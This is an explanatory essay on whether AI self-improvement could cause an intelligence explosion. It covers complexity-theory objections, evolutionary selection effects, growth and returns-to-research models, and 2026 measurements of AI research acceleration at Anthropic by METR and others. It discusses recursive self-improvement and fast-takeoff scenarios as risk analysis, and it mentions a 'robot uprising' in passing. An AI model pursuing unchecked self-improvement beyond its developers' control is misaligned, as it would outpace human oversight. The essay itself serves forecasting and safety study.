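Gwern reconstructs the general argument behind essays like Naam's. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, and that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent could therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and the slightly larger rewards it gained would make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each premise questionable or false.

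The first one fails because hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Gwern also cites a planning program that solved a satisfiability problem with 1.46 million variables.

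Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, shows another way to deal with a hard problem. Simulating the physics exactly is infeasible, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from proteins with known shapes to predict the shapes of many others accurately, without simulating how they fold.

Good approximations also leave little room for greater intelligence to improve on them. That route through 1.9 million cities is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, so even a superintelligence could barely shorten it. Compilers and chip designers solve NP-hard problems too, and where their heuristics are already close to the optimum, a better AI can't gain much. Nobody knows how close today's AI designs are to the best possible ones.

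Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, and Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised hardware can make the same algorithm several orders of magnitude faster. How much this helps depends on how running time grows with the problem size $N$. A computer that becomes 10,000 times faster can handle problems 100 times as large if the time grows as $N^2$, but it can only add 13 to $N$ if the time grows as $2^N$.

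The same calculation applies to acquiring more hardware, which Gwern expects a powerful AI to do on a large scale. This is a good reply to Naam's claim that improvement would stop, but a weaker reply to the claim that improvement would be slow, because building chip factories takes years.

Small advantages can bring large rewards, especially in competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of about 2882 with the program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. By the rating formula, Komodo should score about 94% of the points. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

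This example is better evidence about the power of a superior AI than about takeoff speed. To win, Komodo only has to play better than Carlsen. An AI that does slightly better research than its rivals may win most of the market, but its next discovery is as hard as it would be without rivals.

Gwern's other example is the brain. Humans have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and he thinks each additional neuron probably added less than the one before. Yet the difference was enough for humans to remake the planet. In *New report*, which announces *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky instead takes the growth of hominid brains as evidence that additional brain tissue became more useful to survival and reproduction over time, presumably because the wiring improved. Neither argument measures how hard it was to find the next improvement.

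### Is general intelligence too complex to find?

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more radical barrier. It calls AGI (artificial general intelligence) a "magic wand" because its owner could solve almost any problem by delegating it. Mathematics often rules out such universal tools. For example, running every program that Solomonoff induction would consider, for up to $T$ steps each, takes on the order of $T \cdot 2^T$ steps, which is about $10^{32}$ even for $T = 100$.

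If a formula could rate programs by their intelligence, as Legg and Hutter's measure does in principle, designing an AGI would mean finding a program with a high rating. The post conjectures that this search takes time exponential in the program's length, and that highly intelligent programs have high Kt complexity. If so, no short program could output a highly intelligent one in a feasible time, and a designer who starts with little relevant knowledge would fail, however clever the search.

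The evidence for the conjecture is only suggestive. Its author calls the argument "handwaving" and accepts that the problem might be exponentially hard while human-level intelligence is still achievable. Knowing that the required computation grows exponentially isn't enough to determine where human intelligence lies on the curve.

A high Kt complexity also matters less to a designer who already has much of the necessary information. Suppose a million-bit training program uses $10^{26}$ operations to turn a large body of text into a capable model. Given the text, the model's Kt complexity is at most slightly over a million bits, since the logarithm of the running time adds only about 86. Blind search could never find a million-bit program, but people can write one by building on earlier programs and experiments.

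### What evolution's success shows

Evolution is an obvious objection to the conjecture, because it produced human intelligence with finite resources and no designer. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another LessWrong post, treats this as an upper limit on how hard the necessary algorithms are to find. Commenters replied that evolution used a vast amount of physical "computation", and that its success shows that intelligence is possible but not that it is easy to find.

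The intractability post instead attributes the emergence of intelligence to luck. If the universe is infinite, even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere, and only planets where intelligence arose have anyone who can ask how it happened.

Shulman and Bostrom analysed this selection effect in their commentary on Chalmers's article, and Chalmers discusses their commentary in his reply. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten if it is easy to evolve, and on one in $10^{20}$ if it is hard. In a large enough universe, some planets have intelligent observers either way, and all of these observers find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. They therefore can't infer from their own existence whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

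This conclusion changes under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, the easy hypothesis predicts $10^{19}$ times as many planets with observers, so its weight increases by that factor. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but philosophers disagree about it, partly because it so strongly favours universes with many observers.

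Octopuses provide evidence that avoids the selection effect. They evolved considerable intelligence separately from vertebrates, and human observers could have existed without them. If evolving that much intelligence took extraordinary luck, we wouldn't expect it to have evolved twice on Earth. Chalmers agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that the selection effect doesn't undercut this evidence, though they consider the issue far from settled. The evidence covers only the steps up to octopus-like intelligence, and a later step could still have been extremely improbable.

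The intractability post places the improbable step after that, somewhere between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans. It divides intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity and appeared by chance. Selection then rapidly adapted the easy module to the hard one, which would explain why humans developed so quickly afterwards.

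The timing of the step offers a weak test of the luck hypothesis. A chance event could have happened at any time while Earth can support intelligent life, so if the step came right after some useful preparation for it, that would be evidence against luck. The best candidate for such a preparation is hands, which the post dates to 100 million years ago, and the post assumes that Earth will remain suitable for about 600 million more years. If the step was equally likely at any time in those 700 million years, the chance that it would have happened by now was one in seven. This is too high to rule out luck, but it doesn't support luck either. The author later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

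Because of these doubts, Chalmers gives the argument from evolution a secondary role. He relies mainly on brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, which he expects to be possible within centuries. Even if evolution needed luck to produce brains, people can now study working ones, which develop from a genome in every generation.

### Developers didn't copy the brain

The intractability post concludes from its conjecture that designers couldn't create a better hard module than the human brain's. They would have to reverse-engineer the brain, then either improve its easy module or extract the hard one and write a new easy module around it. The post expected this to take a government project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

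Developers built today's capable systems by training large networks with a fairly regular structure to predict text, then training them further on tasks with feedback. They didn't first have to locate a hard module in the brain. *10 quick takes about AGI* says this surprised even Yudkowsky, who had expected abstract reasoning to be easier to develop than many others did, but thought designers would first need some understanding of the algorithms behind it.

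A defender of the conjecture could reply that human brains wrote the text, so developers did copy the hard module, but from its output rather than its wiring. Self-play programs such as AlphaZero are not counterexamples, because the conjecture exempts systems that master only a narrow field.

This reply preserves the claim that nobody could find general intelligence from nothing, but not the practical prediction, because collecting text is far easier than decoding a brain. It also gives no reason to expect AI to stop improving near human ability. A model that learns from human text can also learn from proof checkers, experiments and other models, and it can find things that people haven't. For example, a Claude model produced the core algorithm in Anthropic's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis.

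### Failed objections don't make a fast takeoff likely

Even if these arguments fail, there may still be a barrier to a fast takeoff. Aaronson similarly adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he also writes that an argument from the absence of counterarguments is weaker the further into the future the claim it supports is about.

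Chalmers shows what is missing from Good's argument with a parody about teaching, prompted by a remark from a teacher in one of his audiences. He defines a superteacher as someone we teach to be better than every existing teacher. Because teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but few people find it convincing. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may impose diminishing returns. AI design may differ from teaching in these respects, but showing that it does requires evidence.

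Some sceptics argue from measurements instead of complexity classes. Thorstad, a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, uses 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper, they found that exponential improvements in hardware led to only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but the intelligence of computers did not increase by the same factor.

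This evidence is better suited to the question than a theorem about worst cases, but it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Each additional 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in that ratio. The finding also measures how much hardware improves performance on particular tasks, not how much a better AI researcher improves the next AI.

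Mathematical models of growth also give advocates of fast takeoff reason for caution. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economics-based models suggest. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagrees with Naam about how soon a singularity will come, but doesn't claim that either of them can prove his view. He compares the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

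### Difficulty that rises at an unknown rate

Naam's basic worry survives these replies. A mind of capability 2 may be more than twice as hard to design as a mind of capability 1, and the difficulty may go on rising with each step. But whether it rises isn't enough to tell us where the process ends. In his model, where each AI designs its successor from scratch in a fixed time, the ceiling depends on the power of capability to which difficulty is proportional:

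| Power | Ceiling, as a multiple of the original team's capability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |

All four cases have non-linear difficulty and converge, but the last one would still be an intelligence explosion by most people's standards. We can't use complexity theory to determine which power is realistic, because its results concern precisely defined problems such as 3-SAT, and nobody has defined "design a better AI" in a way that allows a comparable proof. We also can't use it to determine how long a round of improvement takes. With a power of 1.1, capability passes 100 times the original level after ten rounds, which would take ten weeks if each round took a week and ten years if each took a year.

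## When rising difficulty slows growth and when it does not

Improvements to an AI can arrive faster even as they get harder to find, if each one speeds up the search for the next by enough. A simple model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how large that speedup must be.

Let $E$ be the total search effort so far, starting at 1. Suppose that each doubling of $E$ finds one more bit of improvement, much as each additional bit of program length doubles the cost of a Levin search. The tenth bit then takes 512 times as much search as the first. Suppose also that each bit multiplies the speed of research by $2^g$, where $g$ is some fixed number. After $\log_2 E$ bits the speed is $2^{g \log_2 E} = E^g$. Speed is the rate at which effort accumulates, so

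$$\frac{dE}{dt} = E^g.$$

Each doubling of $E$ takes twice as much search as the one before, but the AI does it $2^g$ times as fast, so it takes $2^{1-g}$ times as long. If $g$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and $E$ grows as a power of time. For $g = 1/2$ it grows roughly as $t^2$, which is what Naam's square law gives if each AI builds on its predecessor's design. If $g$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If $g$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit before $t = 1/(g-1)$, when $E$ reaches infinity.

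A bit might also add a fixed amount to the speed instead of multiplying it. The speed then grows only as $\log E$, which is roughly $\log t$.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the speed changes only when a new bit arrives:

| Effect of each bit on speed | Time to find ten bits | Speed after ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the starting speed once more | 119 years | 11 times |
| Multiplies it by 1.4 ($g = 0.5$) | 75 years | 32 times |
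| Multiplies it by 2 ($g = 1$) | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| Multiplies it by 2.8 ($g = 1.5$) | 3.3 years | 32,768 times |

The amount of search required rises exponentially at the same rate in all four cases. Knowing that each improvement takes twice as much search as the last is therefore not enough to tell whether growth will stall or explode. We also need to know the gain per bit.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

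The number $g$ corresponds to what Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. In his version of the argument for a fizzle, an AI invests an amount of cognitive work $w$ in improving itself and gets a return of $\log(w)$. If it reinvests the return, it gets $\log(w + \log(w))$, and so on. This sequence hardly rises. For a million units of work, with logarithms to base 2, the first return is 19.93, and reinvesting it raises the return by only 0.00003.

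That calculation adds the return to the original million, which counts one unit of performance as one unit of work. This is close to the first row of the table. If each unit of performance instead doubled the AI's working speed, the same logarithmic return would sustain exponential growth.

Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion starts from human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the difficulty of each step doesn't seem to have risen exponentially. He calls this version "incredibly oversimplified". It also addresses only the difficulty of each step. Better brains didn't make natural selection any faster at designing brains, so we can't infer from evolution what $g$ would be for an AI that does its own research.

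### Returns to research effort

Economists have for decades studied a similar quantity, the returns to research effort, which is how much a technology improves for a given proportional rise in the cumulative effort spent on it. In many industries, companies have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. As *From Grind to Grasp* points out, progress can still accelerate if more people work in parallel and shared results save them enough work.

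The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995):

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so the growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays constant. A $\lambda$ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the work they get done, because they duplicate each other's work.

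The result changes if AI systems do the research. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so doubling $A$ lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. $L$ is then proportional to $A$, and the exponent on $A$ becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda > \beta$. If parallel work causes no duplication, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model is the same as before, with $g = 1/\beta$.

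### An estimate below the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In their models, full automation doesn't guarantee either outcome, contrary to Good's argument, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

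They break the feedback into three links and describe each by an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates if the product of the three elasticities, which corresponds to $g$, is above 1.

They estimate that the elasticity of algorithmic efficiency with respect to research effort is about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and find that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Given these two estimates, progress accelerates if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for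 progress to accelerate, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The observed gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, which corresponds to a $g$ of about 0.56. At that value, each doubling of cumulative effort would take about 35% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would mean a lower $g$.

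But the estimate depends heavily on uncertain inputs. They also cite a figure of tenfold, instead of threefold, for yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency. If research effort still only tripled, $g$ would be about 1.2, above the threshold. $g$ could also be lower than they estimate, because they leave out the recent growth in the computing power that AI companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistants grew a hundredfold in six months.

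The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. At the extreme, if the whole fourfold increase came with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, which end when the part that AI can't improve uses most of the computing power. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms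 but not at most other work.

Sales of AI products create another feedback loop, because the revenue pays for more chips and data. In this model, the contributions of the loops add up. If the research loop contributes 0.56, progress accelerates once the economic loops contribute another 0.44, bringing the total to 1. This takeoff would be slower because it depends on new hardware.

### Forethought's estimates for software alone

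Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI could cause an explosion by improving its own software while the hardware stays fixed. Its answer is more favourable to an explosion because it finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the returns to that effort above 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess, from surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.

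The question is then whether progress keeps accelerating. They define $r$ as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, counting any improvement as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. This makes $r$ equivalent to $g$, apart from the effect of duplicated work. They start from data on computer vision and adjust it step by step:

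| Consideration | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training help too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements will run out before full automation | 1.2 |

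Each adjustment involves a judgement. To get from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other adjustments in the same proportions, their final estimate would be about 1.0, which is the threshold. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about 60% of the probability above 1.

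Being above the threshold doesn't guarantee rapid acceleration. By one estimate, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of research by only about 1.2, because some work is duplicated and research requires experiments. With this figure and an $r$ of 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last.

Their simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years of progress. They assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. An eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would produce eight years of software progress. The 60% therefore depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on whether $r$ is above 1. Progress could be dangerously fast even without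 further acceleration. If it started slowly enough, people could have years to respond even while it accelerated.

### Running out of experiments

The $E^g$ model assumes that a faster AI researcher does proportionally more research. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't provide more of it.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Suppose that thinking and computing power are equally important at the start, computing power stays fixed, and thinking rises a hundredfold. Research effort then rises by a factor of 30 if $\sigma$ is 2, 10 if it is 1, and only 2 if it is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited thinking can't more than double research effort.

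In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if thinking and computing can easily replace each other, a company will buy much more computing per employee when its staff become more expensive relative to computing.

The two versions of the estimate gave contradictory results. In one, $\sigma$ is 2.58, so computing and thinking are good substitutes. In the other, it is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean more thinking is useless without more experiments.

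The versions give different results because they count different things. The 2.58 comes from counting raw computing power, whose price fell steeply relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. The −0.10 comes from counting experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with more thinking.

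The data can't show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though that estimate may not define research in the same way as Whitfill and Wu.

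If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires only high enough returns to research, as in the simple model. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if each improvement made further ones so much easier that even a constant human staff would have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

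A ceiling of this kind can still be high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates a similar limit for the case where AI can do only a share $\alpha$ of research tasks and people have to do the rest. With $\sigma$ below 1 and unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed that of the human staff alone by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

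If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times the capacity of the staff alone when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times when it can do 99%.

AI researchers might also find ways to learn more from each experiment. Forethought notes that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper. But these algorithms also make the largest models cheaper to train, so if companies keep building models as large as they can afford, the number of experiments at that scale doesn't rise. It would help more if AI could predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones better than people can.

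Some algorithms may also be useful only in larger training runs. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited training at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would soon stop helping if training runs stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more computing power every year. If AI had to work with a fixed amount of computing power, it might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

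### The time each round takes

The equation $dE/dt = E^g$ also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new model first. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he shows that including it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

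When $g = 2$ and feedback is immediate, $E$ reaches infinity at $t = 1$. If instead each generation takes one unit of time and works at a fixed speed, $E^2$, until its successor is ready, $E$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but $E$ is finite at every date. With generations of this length, $E$ stays finite under any rule that turns one finite number into the next, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date.

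Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Solomonoff's series of halving times, which adds up to four years, meets the first condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on don't meet it, even though they approach zero, because their total grows without limit. It passes ten years after about 12,000 generations.

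If generation times shrink too slowly, larger gains can't produce a singularity, a point in time at which capability becomes infinite. For example, if the $n$th generation takes time $1/n$, there is no singularity even if the capability $A$ is multiplied by $2^A in every generation. But if generation times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, a gain of just $1/n$ per generation is enough to produce one.

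No one expects generation times to approach zero in practice. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Rewriting the tools would probably stop yielding useful changes while the model and the chips stayed the same. If generations can't get any shorter and each one improves capability by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, though perhaps much faster than people achieve now.

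Davidson and Houlden tested how much retraining would slow the software explosion they model. They assumed that each time the pace of progress doubles, the company has to halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. In a typical case, the pace then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five. This hardly changed their results for a single year, because only a limited number of doublings fit into a year. The time needed to train each generation matters more for whether growth can approach infinity than for whether it can be alarmingly fast.

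### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the $E^g$ model, growth faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. This is a peculiarity of using a fixed power. If capability $A$ grows at the rate $f(A)$, the time it takes to get from $A_0$ to infinity is

$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)},$$

and a singularity occurs only if this integral is finite. For $f(A) = A \log A$ it is infinite, although $f$ grows faster than $A$. The solution is

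$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t},$$

a double exponential. The number of digits in $A$ doubles at regular intervals, but $A$ never becomes infinite. Such growth could occur if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, in proportion to its logarithm. With immediate feedback, only a narrow range of functions behaves like this. Once each generation takes a minimum amount of time, anything faster than exponential growth does.

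A rising growth rate is therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity. If growth is 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, capability grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is finite at every $t$. Measuring an exponent above 1 isn't conclusive either. For $A \log A$, the local exponent is $1 + 1/\log A$, which stays above 1 but approaches it as $A$ grows. Measurements over a limited range can't show whether the exponent will stay high enough, so a current estimate of $g$ is some evidence about whether an explosion will happen, but not proof.

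In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. He warns that self-improvement could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Irregular progress

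Real improvements arrive less smoothly than in these equations. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a model with immediate feedback in which ideas arrive at random and each one raises the rate at which later ones arrive. The threshold is unchanged, with an explosion almost certain if the returns are above 1 and impossible otherwise. But the date of the explosion is hard to predict, even for someone who knows all the parameters. The uncertainty is always the same proportion of the remaining time, so a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of two with ten years to go could still be wrong by a factor of two with ten days to go.

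Improvements may also differ greatly in size. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, simulates a system that searches nearby algorithms for a better one and can search a larger region as it becomes more intelligent. In 9 of 14 runs, the system's intelligence made at least one sudden jump after the start, in one case by a factor of about 16. The simulation assigned values to algorithms using a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, in which neighbouring points have similar heights, whereas most real programs are useless and a few are extremely good. niplav later wrote that he no longer really endorsed the post.

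### Where growth would stop

Capability has some upper limit, so all of these models eventually stop applying. The limit determines how far an explosion goes, but it needn't prevent one. In the fourth row of the table at the start, where $g$ is 1.5, a limit at ten bits would stop growth after 3.3 years, at about 33,000 times the original speed. A limit at two bits would stop it after 1.7 years, at 8 times the original speed.

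Growth can slow long before software reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before. If $r$ starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for almost three quarters of the doublings.

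Physical limits are the easiest to identify. The solar system has one star, and a civilisation that spreads to other stars can't travel faster than light. These limits are far beyond present computers. In a software-only explosion, the relevant limit is the best possible algorithm for existing hardware, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist.

Nobody knows how good that algorithm is. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation, software could become between a million and $10^{16}$ times as efficient. They assume that the human brain uses about $10^{24}$ operations in 30 years of learning, and that training the first AI that could automate AI research would take perhaps $10^{28}$. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient, with a range from 100 to a million. They think a further factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$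 is possible, because people learn from little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant material, and have brains limited by biological constraints. They say their estimate of this further factor involves a fair amount of guesswork.

AI may also be unable to reach the best algorithm from its starting point. Ord points out that the best possible neural network could be far worse than the best possible program, and that training data may lack information an AI needs for some skills. An explosion could therefore stop at the limits of the current approach, well short of what the hardware allows.

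## What measurements of AI research in 2026 show

The growth models depend on quantities that theory doesn't supply, such as how much progress a given amount of research produces and how well extra thinking replaces experiments. Several groups tried to measure these quantities in 2026, and the most direct attempt took place inside Anthropic.

### Two years of progress in one

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations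 and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's overall estimate is about 2, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

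The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone who sees only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models rule that out. He also notes that the result surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

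METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. METR (2026) had explained in a July note that such attributions are hard because they require separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed, and because the acceleration becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities.

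Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters more for takeoff speed than the factor of 2.

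An earlier disclosure, from August, had also left out a good deal. In it, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

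### How much faster the researchers must be

METR's public figures describe the output of research, but we also need the input to estimate the returns to research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the input from the output. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If the two contributed equally before, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for a software speedup of 2 to 3 times.

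Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and AI adds only labour, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she suggests that researchers now need to be about 10 times as fast as they would be without AI. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast.

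The squaring assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and computing. At an elasticity of 0.5, adding labour alone could at most double research effort, so it could never triple software progress. METR's result is therefore some evidence against a bottleneck that severe, if AI caused most of the acceleration. But AI might also have helped Anthropic choose better experiments, in which case thinking didn't need to replace as much computing.

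### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, that is, how well they guide a search in which each trial takes computing time. The model under test only describes the experiments. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code on a single graphics processor and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time. The eight tasks include selecting training data and defending a model against adversarial prompts, and all can be scored quickly and precisely.

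Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

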